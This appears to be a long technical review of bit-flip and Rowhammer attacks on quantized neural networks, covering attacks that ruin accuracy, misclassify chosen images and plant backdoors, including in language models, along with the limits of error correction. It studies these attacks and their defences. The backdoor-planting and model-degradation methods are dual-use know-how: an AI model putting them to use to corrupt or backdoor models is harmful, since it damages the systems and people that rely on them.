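Negating an int8 weight usually takes several bit flips. For example, 100 is stored as 01100100 and −100 as 10011100, which differ in five bits. Changing 127 to −127 takes seven flips. An int8 version of the attack would therefore either need more flips than the paper's count or have to change the weights differently.

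The paper shows that some networks can fail without any search based on real images. Testing whether this also holds for an int8 ResNet would require flipping the stored bits of its two's complement codes.

### Language models

The same researchers tested both versions of the attack on language models that work through a problem in writing before answering, using 50 questions from MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems. *Maximal Brain Damage Without Data or Optimization* reports that two sign flips reduced the accuracy of Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model with about 30 billion parameters, from 78% to zero. The damaged model repeated the same sentence over and over.

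Other models were harder to break. When the researchers chose weights by size from the first five blocks of Qwen3-4B, a smaller related model, 30 flips removed only 2.3% of its accuracy. When the attack could use all layers, 14 flips caused total failure. In Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Nano-8B, another open model, 32 flips in the first five blocks caused total failure. Random flips did much less damage. Qwen3-4B still answered 80% of the questions correctly after 100 of them, compared with 86% before.

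Qwen3-30B-A3B uses only a few of its many groups of weights, called experts, for each piece of text. The two flips were in different experts, yet they also disrupted the rest of the model. The researchers suggest that the damaged experts corrupt the stored results for earlier words, which the model uses to generate later ones.

These experiments do not show how an int8 language model would behave. The researchers also flipped exponent bits in all three models, and int8 weights have no exponent bits. A single chosen exponent flip in the first five blocks reduced each model's accuracy to zero. The sign-bit results have the same problem as those for image classifiers, because the attack selects weights by size. Accuracy was also measured on only 50 questions, so each one counts for two percentage points.

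### Changing the label of one picture

Ruining a network is easy to notice, so some attackers may prefer to change only a few of its answers. Bai and colleagues studied the narrowest case, in which the attacker wants an 8-bit network to give one chosen picture a specific wrong label.

They changed only the last layer, and in it only the weights for the picture's correct label and for the attacker's label. In ResNet-18, each label's score depends on 512 weights, so the attacker chooses from 2 × 512 × 8 = 8,192 bits instead of 93.5 million. The attack minimizes

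L₁ + λL₂, with at most k flips

L₁ is zero once the attacker's label has a clearly higher score than all others for the chosen picture. L₂ measures errors on a sample of other pictures, and λ sets how much those errors count. A larger λ protects normal accuracy better but makes the attack more likely to fail.

Such problems are hard because each bit must be exactly 0 or 1, which rules out the small adjustments that gradients can guide. Bai and colleagues replaced this requirement with two continuous ones. Every value must lie between 0 and 1, and the squared distances of all n values from ½ must add up to n/4. No value in that range can contribute more than ¼, so the sum reaches n/4 only if every value is 0 or 1. Their program can then approach a solution gradually. They cannot prove that it always finds one, but it did in their experiments.

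In one experiment, researchers made 1,000 attacks on ResNet-18, using 20 pictures for each of 50 target labels and 512 other pictures to protect normal accuracy. All the attacks succeeded, flipping an average of 7.37 bits each. On the remaining images, the network made about 45 more mistakes per 50,000.

Comparison with other methods shows how much the search matters. Retraining the last layer on the attacker's goal also succeeded every time, but it changed more than 277,000 bits and reduced accuracy to 59.33%. The best of the older attacks needed 18.54 flips on average. An attack designed to redirect whole classes needed 24.57 and succeeded for only 79.3% of the pictures.

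Accuracy fell more on CIFAR-10. An average of 5.57 bit flips in an 8-bit ResNet redirected every chosen image, but accuracy on the other images fell from 92.16% to 88.20%, probably because the two altered labels cover a fifth of all CIFAR-10 images, compared with one in 500 on ImageNet. A routine test would easily reveal a drop of four points, so the claim that such an attack is stealthy is much stronger for networks with many labels.

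Using fewer bits per weight again made little difference. On ImageNet, the attack needed 7.96 flips for a 4-bit ResNet-18, almost the same as at 8 bits. The architecture mattered much more, since an 8-bit VGG network required 69.89 flips. Bai and colleagues attribute part of the difference to VGG's greater width (more channels per layer). However, doubling the width of ResNet-18 raised the number of flips only from 7.37 to 8.48, so width is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

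The attacker has to know the picture in advance, because the calculation uses the exact numbers that the network computes from it at the last layer. The attack suits someone who wants a face-recognition system to misidentify a stored photograph. It is less useful when a camera will record the same person in changing light.

### Planting a backdoor

A backdoor avoids this limitation because the attacker can add the trigger to any image later. The 84-flip backdoor described earlier, from Rakin and colleagues' *TBT*, made the network assign 92% of CIFAR-10 test images containing the trigger to the attacker's chosen class.

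The method again alters only the last layer. It first uses gradients to find the inputs to that layer that most strongly influence the target label. Next, it designs the trigger, a small patch of pixels that drives those inputs to a high value (10 in the experiments). Finally, it adjusts the weights between those inputs and the target label so that high values produce that label, while ordinary pictures are still labeled correctly. The attacker then has to flip the bits that differ between the old and new weights.

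Designing the trigger patch for the network reduces the number of bits the attacker has to flip. The intact network already responds strongly to the patch, so the flips only have to connect that response to the wrong label. Someone who poisons training data can use any patch, because the network learns to recognize it during training. The bit-flip attack needed no training data and used a random batch of 128 test images.

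Results also depended on the target class, so a single success rate can hide large differences between targets. The attack was hardest when the target was class 3 (cats), 4 (deer) or 6 (frogs). Accuracy without the trigger was highest when the target was class 9 (trucks).

The last step of the method adjusts the weights first and counts the changed bits afterwards, so it does not minimize the number of flips. When Bai and colleagues used the method to redirect single pictures in ResNet-18 on ImageNet, it needed 577 flips on average, while their own search needed 7.37. Redirecting single pictures is a different goal from planting a backdoor, but the gap suggests that 84 flips are also far more than a backdoor needs.

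Int8 arithmetic does not rule out a backdoor that needs very few bit flips. Suppose the last layer has a scale of 0.005 and the trigger drives one of its inputs to 10. If the weight connecting that input to the target label is negative, flipping its sign bit raises the weight by 0.64 and the label's score by 6.4, which may be enough to make the network choose that label. For an ordinary picture that produces an input of 0.1, the same flip would raise the score by only 0.064. The attacker would need a last-layer input that stays close to zero for ordinary pictures but responds strongly to some trigger.

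An attacker has more freedom with a floating-point network, because one flip can change a weight by more than 128s, the limit for int8. Quantizing the activations as well would probably restrict the attacker further. The developer sets the activations' range using ordinary images, and the network clips anything above it, so a trigger could not push an activation far beyond the values that those images produce.

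### What the attacks take for granted

Progressive bit search, the attack on single pictures and the backdoor all assume that the attacker knows every weight exactly, because the attacker needs the weights to calculate the gradients and to design the backdoor's trigger. All three attacks also require some typical pictures. The main experiments on ResNet-18 used a few hundred at most, except for the backdoor on ImageNet, which used 768.

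The attacker must also know where each weight is stored. Bai and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the parameters' location in memory, and *DeepNcode* assumes that the attacker can find their physical addresses. The attacker cannot learn either from a copy of the model alone, because the victim's operating system decides where in memory to place the file.

Finally, the searches allow the attacker to flip any bit, in either direction. The VGG16 experiment by Rakin and colleagues gives some idea of what a more restricted attacker could do, since 20 flips in the first layer, which has only 1,728 weights (13,824 bits), were enough to reduce accuracy to the level of guessing. The attacker does not depend on one particular set of bits. Rakin and colleagues also found that training the network to withstand single flips did not stop the attack.

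But in that experiment the attacker could still choose freely among all the bits of an especially sensitive layer. The attack failed when it was restricted to the last layer. In real memory, the flippable cells are scattered, and each usually changes in only one direction, so the 13 bits that a search selects may include none that the attacker can flip.

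## Demonstrations on real memory chips

The limits of real memory make an attack on int8 weights harder but not impossible. In *DeepHammer*, Yao, Rakin and Fan (2020) reduced the accuracy of an 8-bit VGG-16 to that of random guessing by physically flipping 13 bits in a desktop computer's memory.

### How Rowhammer flips a bit

DRAM stores each bit as electric charge in a capacitor. The capacitors sit in rows and slowly leak, so the memory has to refresh every row, typically every 64 milliseconds. Reading a row requires activating it, and each activation makes the capacitors in nearby rows leak slightly faster. If a program activates a row often enough before the next refresh, a neighbouring capacitor may lose so much charge that its bit changes. The program accesses only its own memory, so the usual ban on writing to another program's data does not prevent this change.

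Newer memory is easier to disturb because its cells are packed more closely. *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) cites tests in which the number of activations needed for a first flip fell from 139,000 in DDR3 memory to about 10,000 in its successor, DDR4. Most DDR4 modules therefore include a protection that looks for heavily used rows and refreshes their neighbours early, but researchers have repeatedly bypassed it.

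The attacker still has little control over which cells flip and in which direction. Manufacturing leaves small differences between cells, and only the most sensitive ones flip. Hammering drains a cell's charge, so a flippable cell normally changes in only one direction, from 1 to 0 if a full capacitor stands for 1 and from 0 to 1 if it stands for 0. In *ROBBIN*, Roy, Wang and colleagues (2026) mapped three DDR4 modules from different manufacturers and found flippable cells in 7.1%, 36.7% and 60.9% of their pages. A page is the unit in which an operating system manages memory, usually 4,096 bytes, so it can hold 4,096 int8 weights. With enough hammering, the number of flips in a memory row became stable from one attempt to the next, which makes a map of the flippable cells useful for a later attack.

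The developers of Blacksmith, a program that looks for ways around the DDR4 protection, tested 40 modules. Abumandour and colleagues report that between 0.11 and 2,065 of every million bits in the hammered rows flipped, with a median of 33, or about one bit per page. The hammered rows held pseudorandom data, so a cell that can change only from 1 to 0 counted only if it held a 1.

To attack a particular weight, the attacker must therefore run a program on the same machine as the network, using the same memory chips. The attacker also needs a map of the flippable cells, and the page holding the weight must be stored so that the bit to be changed falls on a suitable cell.

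### The chance of hitting exact bits

Suppose an attack needs to flip r particular bits, each in a different page. A page can end up in many places in memory, but a bit always keeps its position within the page. A place is suitable only if it has a flippable cell at that position. Abumandour and colleagues use this to calculate the attack's chance of success.

Let p be the share of bits that flip, and let m be the number of page-sized places that the attacker has searched for flippable cells. A single place is unsuitable for a given bit with probability 1 − p. If the attacker divides the places evenly among the r bits, each bit has m/r of them, and all are unsuitable with probability (1 − p)^(m/r). At least one is suitable with the remaining probability, and this has to happen for all r bits:

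P = (1 − (1 − p)^(m/r))^r

For the median module, p is 0.000033. One GiB of memory contains 262,144 pages. If the attack must flip 11 bits, the median number that ruined ResNet-50 in the unrestricted search by Rakin and colleagues, dividing the pages equally among them gives each bit about 23,800 candidate pages. The chance that at least one of a bit's candidate pages is suitable is about 54%, and the chance that all 11 bits have a suitable page is about 0.1%.

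The result depends strongly on how many bits the attack needs and how much memory the attacker has searched. The table shows the formula's results for the median module.

| Exact bits needed | 1 GiB searched | 4 GiB searched |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.98% | almost 100% |
| 5 | 38% | 99.5% |
| 11 | 0.1% | 62% |
| 24 | less than one in a trillion | 0.15% |

A patient attacker can improve the odds considerably by mapping more memory. In *Don't Knock! Rowhammer at the Backdoor of DNN Models*, Tol, Islam and colleagues (2021) needed 94 minutes to map 128 MB. At that speed, 1 GiB would take about 12.5 hours and 4 GiB about two days.

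The formula does not cover two exact bits in the same page, which are much harder to flip because a single page of memory must have flippable cells at both positions. Assuming 34 flippable cells per page, Tol and colleagues estimated that their 128 MB of memory was almost certain to contain a suitable page for one exact bit, but had a 3% chance of containing one for two bits and a 0.003% chance for three. These figures may be too high, because the 128 MB contained 381,962 flippable cells, an average of about 12 per page rather than 34.

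### Searching only among flippable bits

Yao and colleagues avoided most of this problem by mapping the memory first. Their program then ranked bits by gradient, much as progressive bit search does, but skipped any bit for which the memory had no cell in the right position that flipped in the right direction. The search can work despite this restriction because a network has many different sets of harmful bits. For VGG-16, the paper lists three sets, of 13, 18 and 20 bits.

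All the networks had int8 weights. The table shows the smallest number of flips the search found for each network. The accuracies after the attack assume that every chosen bit flips. Fashion-MNIST contains pictures of clothing, and Speech Commands contains recordings of spoken words.

| Dataset (chance accuracy) | Network | Accuracy before, % | Accuracy after, % | Flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST (10%) | LeNet | 90.20 | 10.00 | 3 |
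| Speech Commands (8.33%) | VGG-11 | 96.36 | 3.43 | 5 |
| Speech Commands (8.33%) | VGG-13 | 96.38 | 3.25 | 7 |
| CIFAR-10 (10%) | ResNet-20 | 90.70 | 10.92 | 21 |
| CIFAR-10 (10%) | AlexNet | 84.40 | 10.46 | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 (10%) | VGG-11 | 89.40 | 10.27 | 3 |
| CIFAR-10 (10%) | VGG-16 | 93.24 | 10.82 | 13 |
| ImageNet (0.1%) | SqueezeNet | 57.00 | 0.16 | 18 |
| ImageNet (0.1%) | MobileNet-V2 | 72.01 | 0.19 | 2 |
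| ImageNet (0.1%) | ResNet-18 | 69.52 | 0.19 | 24 |
| ImageNet (0.1%) | ResNet-34 | 72.78 | 0.18 | 23 |
| ImageNet (0.1%) | ResNet-50 | 75.56 | 0.17 | 23 |

Yao and colleagues carried out the three VGG-16 attacks on a desktop computer with DDR3 memory. Accuracy fell to 10.82%, 10.70% and 10.88%, and the hammering took between 66 and 96 seconds. The first figure matches the calculated one, as expected if only the 13 intended bits flipped. Additional flips sometimes repaired part of the damage, and more than 60% of the vulnerable pages had at least two flippable cells, so the researchers had to hammer without flipping the unwanted ones.

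The three ImageNet ResNets needed about twice as many flips as in the unrestricted search by Rakin and colleagues. Much of the difference may come from the search method rather than the memory. For ResNet-20, the search by Yao and colleagues needed 21 flips with the memory restriction and 20 without it, while the median in the earlier work was 10.

More than 70% of the chosen bits changed from 1 to 0. Yao and colleagues suggest that this is because most weights are zero and the few others matter most. Another possible explanation is int8 arithmetic. In the three published sets for VGG-16, 45 of the 51 bits appear to be sign bits. Changing a sign bit from 1 to 0 raises the weight, and ReLU limits only downward errors.

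The paper describes its DDR3 memory as highly vulnerable, with about 600,000 flippable cells in 4 GB. That is roughly 17 per million bits, only half the median that Blacksmith later measured on DDR4. To simulate less vulnerable memory, Yao and colleagues kept a random 10%, 1% or 0.1% of these cells and repeated the search on four CIFAR-10 networks. With 1% of the cells, or about 0.17 per million bits, the attack reduced ResNet-20's accuracy only to 15.75%. With 0.1%, it failed on ResNet-20 and missed its target on VGG-16, but AlexNet and VGG-11 generally remained vulnerable. ResNet-20 has only 270,000 weights and fills fewer than 70 pages, so the search has few bits to choose from. A larger network provides more, so it can be easier to attack on memory with few flippable cells.

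The final step is fast, but mapping the memory beforehand took about 80 hours, or about five hours for each of its 16 banks.

### Backdoors on real memory

The memory has to meet stricter requirements for a backdoor because the attacker also has to preserve normal accuracy. The earlier *TBT* method changes only the last layer, which in ResNet-20 fits in a single page. Tol and colleagues tried to match 44 bits that *TBT* chose to cells in their memory, and only one could flip. The attack success rate, here the share of images with the trigger that receive the attacker's label, was 4.71% instead of the expected 95.43%.

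They therefore designed a backdoor that needs at most one flip in any page and spreads the flips over the whole network. It required ten flips among the 2.2 million bits of an int8 ResNet-20 trained on CIFAR-10. After the attack on memory, the network gave the attacker's label to 92.67% of images with the trigger, and its accuracy on ordinary images fell from 91.78% to 89.04%. They had calculated slightly better results for the ten flips alone, with a success rate of 94.62% and an accuracy of 91.24%. The difference is probably due to the hammering also changing about four other bits in each target page.

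The attack needed far more flips on larger networks, such as 1,475 for an int8 ResNet-50 on ImageNet. It succeeded 96.20% of the time on that network, but accuracy fell from 76.13% to 68.94%, which an ordinary test would reveal. The result is also weaker evidence about hardware, because Tol and colleagues obtained their memory results by keeping only the changes for which they had found a flippable cell, so they may have calculated the figures for the larger networks without physically flipping every bit.

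Roy and colleagues designed their attack to account for the unintended flips. For each promising page of the network, their program tries up to 20 places in memory, applying all the flips each place would cause and measuring the effect on the backdoor and on ordinary accuracy. It keeps the best combination and moves on to the next page. The program can therefore use unintended flips that help the attacker, and it rejects places whose flips do too much damage before the attack begins.

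The tests used int8 and 32-bit floating-point versions of ResNet-20 and VGG-16 on the three DDR4 modules. The success rate was close to 90% or higher in every case, and accuracy stayed above 83%. The int8 ResNet-20 needed 70 to 86 flips, and its accuracy fell from 90.73% to an average of 85.4%. The int8 VGG-16 needed 201 to 434 flips, but its accuracy fell only from 93.56% to 91.4%.

Roy and colleagues also ran Tol and colleagues' method on the same modules. Counting unintended flips, it changed 100 to 115 bits in the int8 ResNet-20, so such an attack can physically change far more bits than the headline figure of ten. In the int8 VGG-16, it changed more than 3,300 bits on two of the modules. Average accuracy was still 91.8%, which agrees with the experiments on random flips, but the success rate was only about 63%.

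Unintended flips did much more harm in floating-point networks than in int8 ones. Roy and colleagues tested *OneFlip*, an earlier attack designed to plant a backdoor in a floating-point network with a single flip. On the three modules, the attack reduced VGG-16's accuracy from 93.34% to 75.2%, 52.5% and 66.7%. An attacker who wants to stay unnoticed may find an int8 network an easier target, because the accidental flips that come with the intended one do less damage.

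These success rates also include the effect of the trigger itself, a patch that covers about a tenth of the picture. When Roy and colleagues kept the int8 ResNet-20 off the flippable pages on one module, the trigger still produced the attacker's label for 62% of images. With the physical flips, the share was 95%, so the altered weights contributed about 33 percentage points.

The paper also reports results for an int8 ResNet-50 on ImageNet. The success rate was 97.7%, and accuracy fell from 88.8% to 84.9%. The paper does not say that this test was run on a real memory chip. The starting accuracy is well above the usual 76% or so for ResNet-50, so it may come from a different measure or selection of images.

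### Flips in graphics memory

Graphics processors (GPUs) run many of the largest networks and have their own memory. In *GPUHammer*, Lin and colleagues presented the first Rowhammer attack on a separate graphics card, an NVIDIA RTX A6000 with GDDR6 memory. With the card's error-correcting code switched off, they found only eight flippable bits in the four banks they hammered. They found no flips on two other cards, an A100 and an RTX 3080.

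The damaged networks had 16-bit floating-point weights. One flip in the top exponent bit reduced ResNet-50's ImageNet accuracy from 80.26% to 0.08%. This was the worst result of 50 attempts, each of which exposed a different weight to the same flippable cell. Eight attempts were enough to remove more than 99% of accuracy on average across five networks. Two other flips landed in mantissa bits and had almost no effect. Lin and colleagues also tried 32-bit floating-point networks, but none of their eight cells lined up with a top exponent bit.

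They did not test an int8 network. Eight flips would probably not have been enough for an int8 ResNet, since the published searches on ImageNet needed at least 11 well-chosen flips. Eight may be enough for other int8 networks, as MobileNet-V2 failed after two.

Later attacks found more flippable bits. Three of them, GeForge, GPUBreach and GDDRHammer, instead altered page tables, the records that determine which parts of memory a program may access. An attacker who corrupts a page table can gain control of the whole computer. *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) compares these attacks with its own. The table shows its counts converted to flips per million bits.

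| Attack | Card | Flips per GB | Flips per million bits | Altered data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer | RTX A6000 | 16 | 0.002 | floating-point weights |
| GeForge | RTX A6000 | 18 | 0.002 | page tables |
| GPUBreach | RTX A6000 | 45 | 0.005 | page tables |
| GDDRHammer | RTX A6000 | 758 | 0.09 | page tables |
| GPUThor | RTX A4000 | 72,768 | 8.5 | page tables |
| GPUThor | RTX A4500 | 75,024 | 8.7 | page tables |
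| GPUThor | RTX A6000 | 114,488 | 13 | page tables |
| GPUThor | RTX A5000 | 377,552 | 44 | page tables |

The number of flips found on the A6000 rose more than 7,000-fold in about a year because of better hammering of the same model of card. A low flip count is therefore weak evidence about the memory itself, since a first attack that finds eight flips may be a poor attack.

With error correction off, the A6000 now has nearly as many flippable bits per million as the DDR3 memory that Yao and colleagues used against int8 networks, and the A5000 has more. A shortage of flippable cells therefore no longer protects int8 weights on these cards. A *DeepHammer*-style attack on them looks feasible, but this is an inference, since GPUThor's demonstrations target page tables. GPUThor also reports no flips on the tested cards that use HBM (the memory common in data-centre processors), GDDR6X or newer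 GDDR6 designs.

### What error correction stops

These cards can store extra bits that let the memory hardware repair errors. NVIDIA does not publish the details, but Lin and colleagues infer from their tests that one extra byte protects every 16 bytes of data, which can hold 16 int8 weights. The code corrects one flipped bit in such a group and detects two. Three flips can look like a single error elsewhere, so the hardware flips a fourth bit to correct it and passes on the wrong data without a warning.

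Error correction was enough to stop the earlier GPU attacks, because their flips were too sparse for two to fall in the same group. With error correction off, GPUThor produced 387 double flips and two triple flips within 16-byte groups across its four cards. Lin and colleagues then hammered four banks on the A6000 for about a day each with error correction on. They recorded 94 errors that the hardware detected but could not correct, and one that it did not detect.

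A detected error stops every program on the card and requires a reset. Lin and colleagues estimate that about one error an hour would make a cloud machine unavailable for some 5.5 hours a day. They also found that running programs can use the corrupted data for about 10 milliseconds before the card stops them. That was long enough to take over the host computer through a damaged page table if a common protection against unauthorised memory access by devices was off. The single undetected error allowed a takeover even with that protection on. In both cases, finding suitable bits took about four days, and the final attack took less than two minutes.

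Error correction remains a serious obstacle to attacks on int8 weights. Ruining a ResNet takes a dozen or more lasting changes at chosen positions, but four days of hammering produced only one undetected error, at an unchosen position. An attacker who gains full control of the computer avoids this obstacle because they can rewrite the weights directly.

Lin and colleagues reported the A6000 vulnerability to NVIDIA in January 2025. NVIDIA has confirmed it and recommends error correction as the main defence against Rowhammer on GPUs. The researchers reported GPUThor on 29 April 2026 and, at NVIDIA's request, kept it confidential until 25 August, when the company planned to release a security notice. According to *GPUHammer*, error correction is off by default on cards such as the A6000, and switching it on slowed machine-learning programs by 3% to 10% and used about 6.5% of the memory. Error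 correction still makes an attack considerably harder, but the GPUThor results show that it is not a complete defence.

### Attacks outside the laboratory

Researchers carried out all of these attacks on their own or rented machines, so the results are not evidence that anyone has used Rowhammer against a neural network outside research. A lack of known cases would be only weak evidence that none has occurred because, as Roy and colleagues point out, reloading the model from disk erases the altered weights and thus the evidence of an attack.

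## Measurements of the values that stay at 32 bits

Attacks on int8 weights depend on flipping particular bits, which is often impossible in real memory. CoarseHammer, an attack by Abumandour and colleagues, avoids this problem by flipping random bits in the high-precision tensors, the small arrays that a quantized network keeps at 32 bits. In image classifiers, these are mainly the biases. They held only 0.2% to 9.7% of the bits in the six classifiers tested, yet a few random flips there were often enough to ruin the network. Quantization therefore protects against random flips only in the int8 weights.

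### What a flip does to a 32-bit bias

Flipping bit k of an int32 bias changes it by ±2ᵏ × s, just as in a weight, but k can be as high as 31 instead of 7. In the earlier example layer, s is 0.0001 for the bias, so a bias of 0.1 has the code 1,000, and the 8-bit output covers 0 to 2.55. The table shows the effect on an output that should be 0.35.

| Flipped bit of the bias | Change in the bias | Output |
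|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0.35 |
| 3 | −0.0008 | 0.35 |
| 10 | +0.10 | 0.45 |
| 14 | +1.64 | 1.99 |
| 15 | +3.28 | 2.55 |
| 30 | +107,374 | 2.55 |
| 31 (sign) | −214,748 | 0 |

Flipping one bit of a weight shifts the sum by at most 128 × 255 = 32,640 accumulator steps, because the sign bit changes the weight's code by 128 and an 8-bit input is at most 255 steps from zero. Flipping bit 15 of a bias shifts the sum by 32,768, so flipping any of the top 17 bits of a bias (bits 15 to 31) shifts the sum further than the worst flip in a weight.

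An error in a bias adds the same amount to every output of the channel, whereas the effect of an error in a weight depends on the input. In ResNet-18's first layer, the bias error appears at all 12,544 output positions for every image. Clipping then holds the channel at its upper or lower limit, so its values stay within the next layer's normal input range but no longer depend on the image.

If the accumulator wraps around when it overflows, flipping the sign bit of the bias always flips the sign bit of the total. After ReLU, the channel outputs its maximum where it should have output zero, and zero where it should have output a positive value.

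### Which software stores biases this way

Google requires int32 biases for convolutional and fully connected layers. ONNX, a common format for exchanging networks between programs, follows the same scheme. Its *QLinearConv* sets the bias scale to the input scale times the weight scale, and the onnxruntime code-change note *fix(quantization): validate bias scale in QDQ Conv → QLinearConv fusion* describes the bias as an int32.

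Other software lets developers choose the width of the biases. AMD's *Full List of Quantization Configuration Features* includes options for 32 bits, 16 bits or the same width as the weights. *Designing DNNs for a trade-off between robustness and processing performance* (Gutiérrez-Zaballa, Basterretxea and Echanobe, 2024) reports that AMD's Vitis AI tool uses 8-bit biases. It also compares 8-bit and 32-bit biases in a network that labels every pixel of a road scene. The network's overall score differed by less than 0.08 points, so 32-bit biases were hardly necessary for accuracy, at least in that network.

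PyTorch stores biases in floating point. Of its two int8 libraries, FBGEMM adds the bias without quantizing it, and QNNPACK converts it to int32 during the computation, according to an answer in the PyTorch forum thread *Bias in MobileNet V2 int8 model*. This conversion may be why *Resilient Neural Networks at the Edge* (Abumandour, 2024), a master's thesis that preceded CoarseHammer, describes PyTorch's biases as int32. The CoarseHammer paper describes them as floating-point.

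Quantized language models also keep some floating-point values, especially normalization weights, which rescale the activations between layers. The official Llama 3.2 and Gemma 2 files in GGUF, a popular format for running models on ordinary computers, store these weights as 32-bit floats.

Most of the danger in a floating-point bias, as in a floating-point weight, comes from the top exponent bit. In the int32 example above, flipping any one of about half of the bits pushes the output to a limit.

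*Evaluating Single Event Upsets in Deep Neural Networks for Semantic Segmentation* describes the effect of bit flips in a floating-point network that chose among six classes for each pixel, with one last-layer bias per class. Flipping the top exponent bit of a positive bias made the network assign that bias's class to every pixel, and flipping it in a negative bias made the class disappear from the output. From the frequency of each class, the researchers predicted that such a flip would change 37% of the pixels on average, and they measured 34%.

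### Comparing biases with weights

Abumandour and colleagues flipped one random bit at a time in six int8 image and sound classifiers, 200 times per tensor, and recorded the squared change in the network's final scores. The squared change was 65 to 12,000 times as large for a flip in the median bias tensor as for one in the median int8 tensor, depending on the network. The change itself was therefore roughly 8 to 110 times as large.

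The errors also spread further. After a single random flip in a high-precision tensor of ResNet-18, a median of 54% of the activations changed by more than a tenth, compared with 1% after a flip in an int8 tensor. The network started at 95.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10, and the median loss was 75 percentage points after a flip in a high-precision tensor and zero after a flip in an int8 tensor.

CoarseHammer is a new preprint, and nobody appears to have published a reply or an independent replication. However, earlier work supports its central observation. In his thesis, Abumandour flipped every bit of three small int8 networks, one at a time, and found that serious damage was concentrated in a few short stretches of the file, which held the high-precision tensors. Gutiérrez-Zaballa and colleagues, a separate group, injected 1,550 single-bit errors into each set of parameters in an int8 version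 of their road-scene network with 32-bit biases, and found that only the biases were sensitive.

These results help explain why earlier tests with random flips looked so reassuring. Once batch normalization is folded into the convolutions, the standard ResNet-18 has 5,800 biases. At 32 bits each, they make up about 0.2% of the network's bits, so 100 random flips across the whole network would have only an 18% chance of hitting a bias. Rakin and colleagues flipped random bits only in the weights, so they could not have hit one. Hong and colleagues' exhaustive test of an 8-bit LeNet-5 also seems to have excluded 32-bit values, since it covered about eight bits for each of the network's 62,600 parameters.

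Abumandour and colleagues repeated the usual random test on their own networks, with up to 64 flips spread over all the bits. Median accuracy was almost unchanged in five of the six classifiers. The exception was DS-CNN, a small network that recognizes spoken words and keeps 9.7% of its bits in int32 tensors. It fell to chance accuracy in 33.4% of the runs. Random faults are therefore more dangerous to small networks, where biases take up a larger share of the memory.

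### Random flips aimed at the right tensors

CoarseHammer needs no weights, gradients or sample data, because an attacker can identify the targets from the architecture alone, by their bit width and size. The researchers first assumed that every selected bit would flip, then flipped randomly chosen bits in the high-precision tensors until accuracy fell to chance level or they reached a fixed limit on flips.

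The attack reduced each of the six classifiers to chance accuracy within 32 flips in at least 89.8% of 1,000 runs. ResNet-50 was the hardest, with a median of 14 flips in the successful runs. Four networks, including ResNet-18, needed a median of only two to four. Progressive bit search needed between 6 and 19 flips on those four, even though it had access to every weight. That search considered only the int8 weights, so the comparison is better evidence of how vulnerable the targets are than of how good the search is. An attacker who knew the biases and could choose among their bits should do at least as well.

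The results depend on the network, though. In Abumandour's thesis, 32 random flips in the high-precision tensors of another int8 ResNet-50 removed a tenth of its accuracy in only 52.8% of runs, and the attack could not reduce its accuracy to chance with a practical number of flips. That network started at 84.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 96.1% for the one in the later paper. The two works do not show whether training, conversion or something else explains the large difference in results.

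Both also tested their ResNets on CIFAR-10 rather than ImageNet, so the results do not show how many bit flips an int8 ResNet trained on ImageNet would withstand.

Abumandour and colleagues flipped bits in the normalization weights and attention biases of the four language models, which had about 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters. They measured accuracy on multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test of general knowledge and reasoning with a chance accuracy of 25%. For each model, accuracy fell to chance within 64 flips in at least 81.5% of 200 runs. The hardest to degrade, Qwen2.5-1.5B, took a median of 24 flips in the successful runs.

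The number format may explain why these models needed more flips than most of the classifiers. If a model failed only when a flip hit the top exponent bit of a 32-bit float, 64 random flips would make it fail in about 87% of runs, which is close to the lowest measured rate. This is a rough check, since flipping other bits can also do damage.

Some failures in language models start outside the high-precision tensors. These tensors hold less than 0.04% of the bits, so 64 flips spread over a whole model have at most a 2.6% chance of hitting one. Yet such flips reduced one or more of the models to chance-level performance in 12.5% of runs. Most of those failures must have started in the quantized weights, possibly in the scales stored with them. *Rotated Robustness* (2026) warns that existing protections against bit flips are insufficient for scales. CoarseHammer does not target scales, so its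 results provide little evidence of how vulnerable they are.

A search that uses knowledge of the model can succeed with far fewer bit flips. *SBFA* (2025) searched several language models for the most damaging single bit. When the search could choose from the remaining 16-bit floating-point values as well as the int8 weights, one flip was typically enough to cause the greatest possible damage.

### Any bit instead of exact bits

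An attacker who accepts any bit in a bias needs much less from the memory. With m places searched and a share p of bits flippable, as before, suppose that the target tensors have L bits in C pages. Each target page then has m/C possible places. The attack fails completely only if none of those places has a flippable cell under any target bit, so the chance of at least one useful flip is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^(mL/C)

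The exponent contains L/C, the average number of target bits per page. If each page holds 64 biases, L/C is 2,048, so every place offers 2,048 chances instead of one. With 1 GiB searched and only 0.01 flippable bits per million, the probability is 99.5%, compared with 0.26% for one exact bit.

For the six classifiers, Abumandour and colleagues calculated probabilities between 94.8% and 100% at that rate. The rate is less than a tenth of that in the best of the 40 memory modules that Blacksmith's developers tested. An attack that needed 28 exact bits would have a chance of about 2 in 10¹¹³. Memory with few flippable cells therefore protects well against attacks on chosen weight bits but poorly against this attack. The formula assumes that flippable cells are scattered independently and that the attacker can use every place in the searched memory.

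One useful flip may not be enough to ruin a network, so the researchers also ran the whole attack on simulated memory. At 0.01 flippable bits per million, it reduced accuracy to chance in up to 84% of runs, depending on the network. Progressive bit search, *DeepHammer* and a third attack on weights never did. At the two lowest rates, *DeepHammer* made more flips than CoarseHammer on every network, but those flips did less damage.

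The advantage is smaller if the attacker only wants to remove a tenth of the accuracy. By that measure, *DeepHammer* did better in four of the 24 combinations of network and memory.

### Narrower weights and further training

Reducing the weights to 6 or 4 bits does not protect the network, because the biases usually stay at 32 bits. The table shows how often CoarseHammer reduced accuracy to chance.

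| Network | 6-bit weights | 4-bit weights |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-8 | 98.1% | 98.7% |
| ResNet-18 | 97.1% | 94.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 96% | 96% |

Further training does not change the size or format of the tensors either. To test whether the tensors remain vulnerable, Abumandour and colleagues trained the six classifiers for another 50 epochs (passes through the training data) and flipped up to four bits at the start of each epoch. Training changed as many as 40.1% of the int8 weights, but accuracy on four of the networks still fell to chance in every run, after a median of at most 18 flips.

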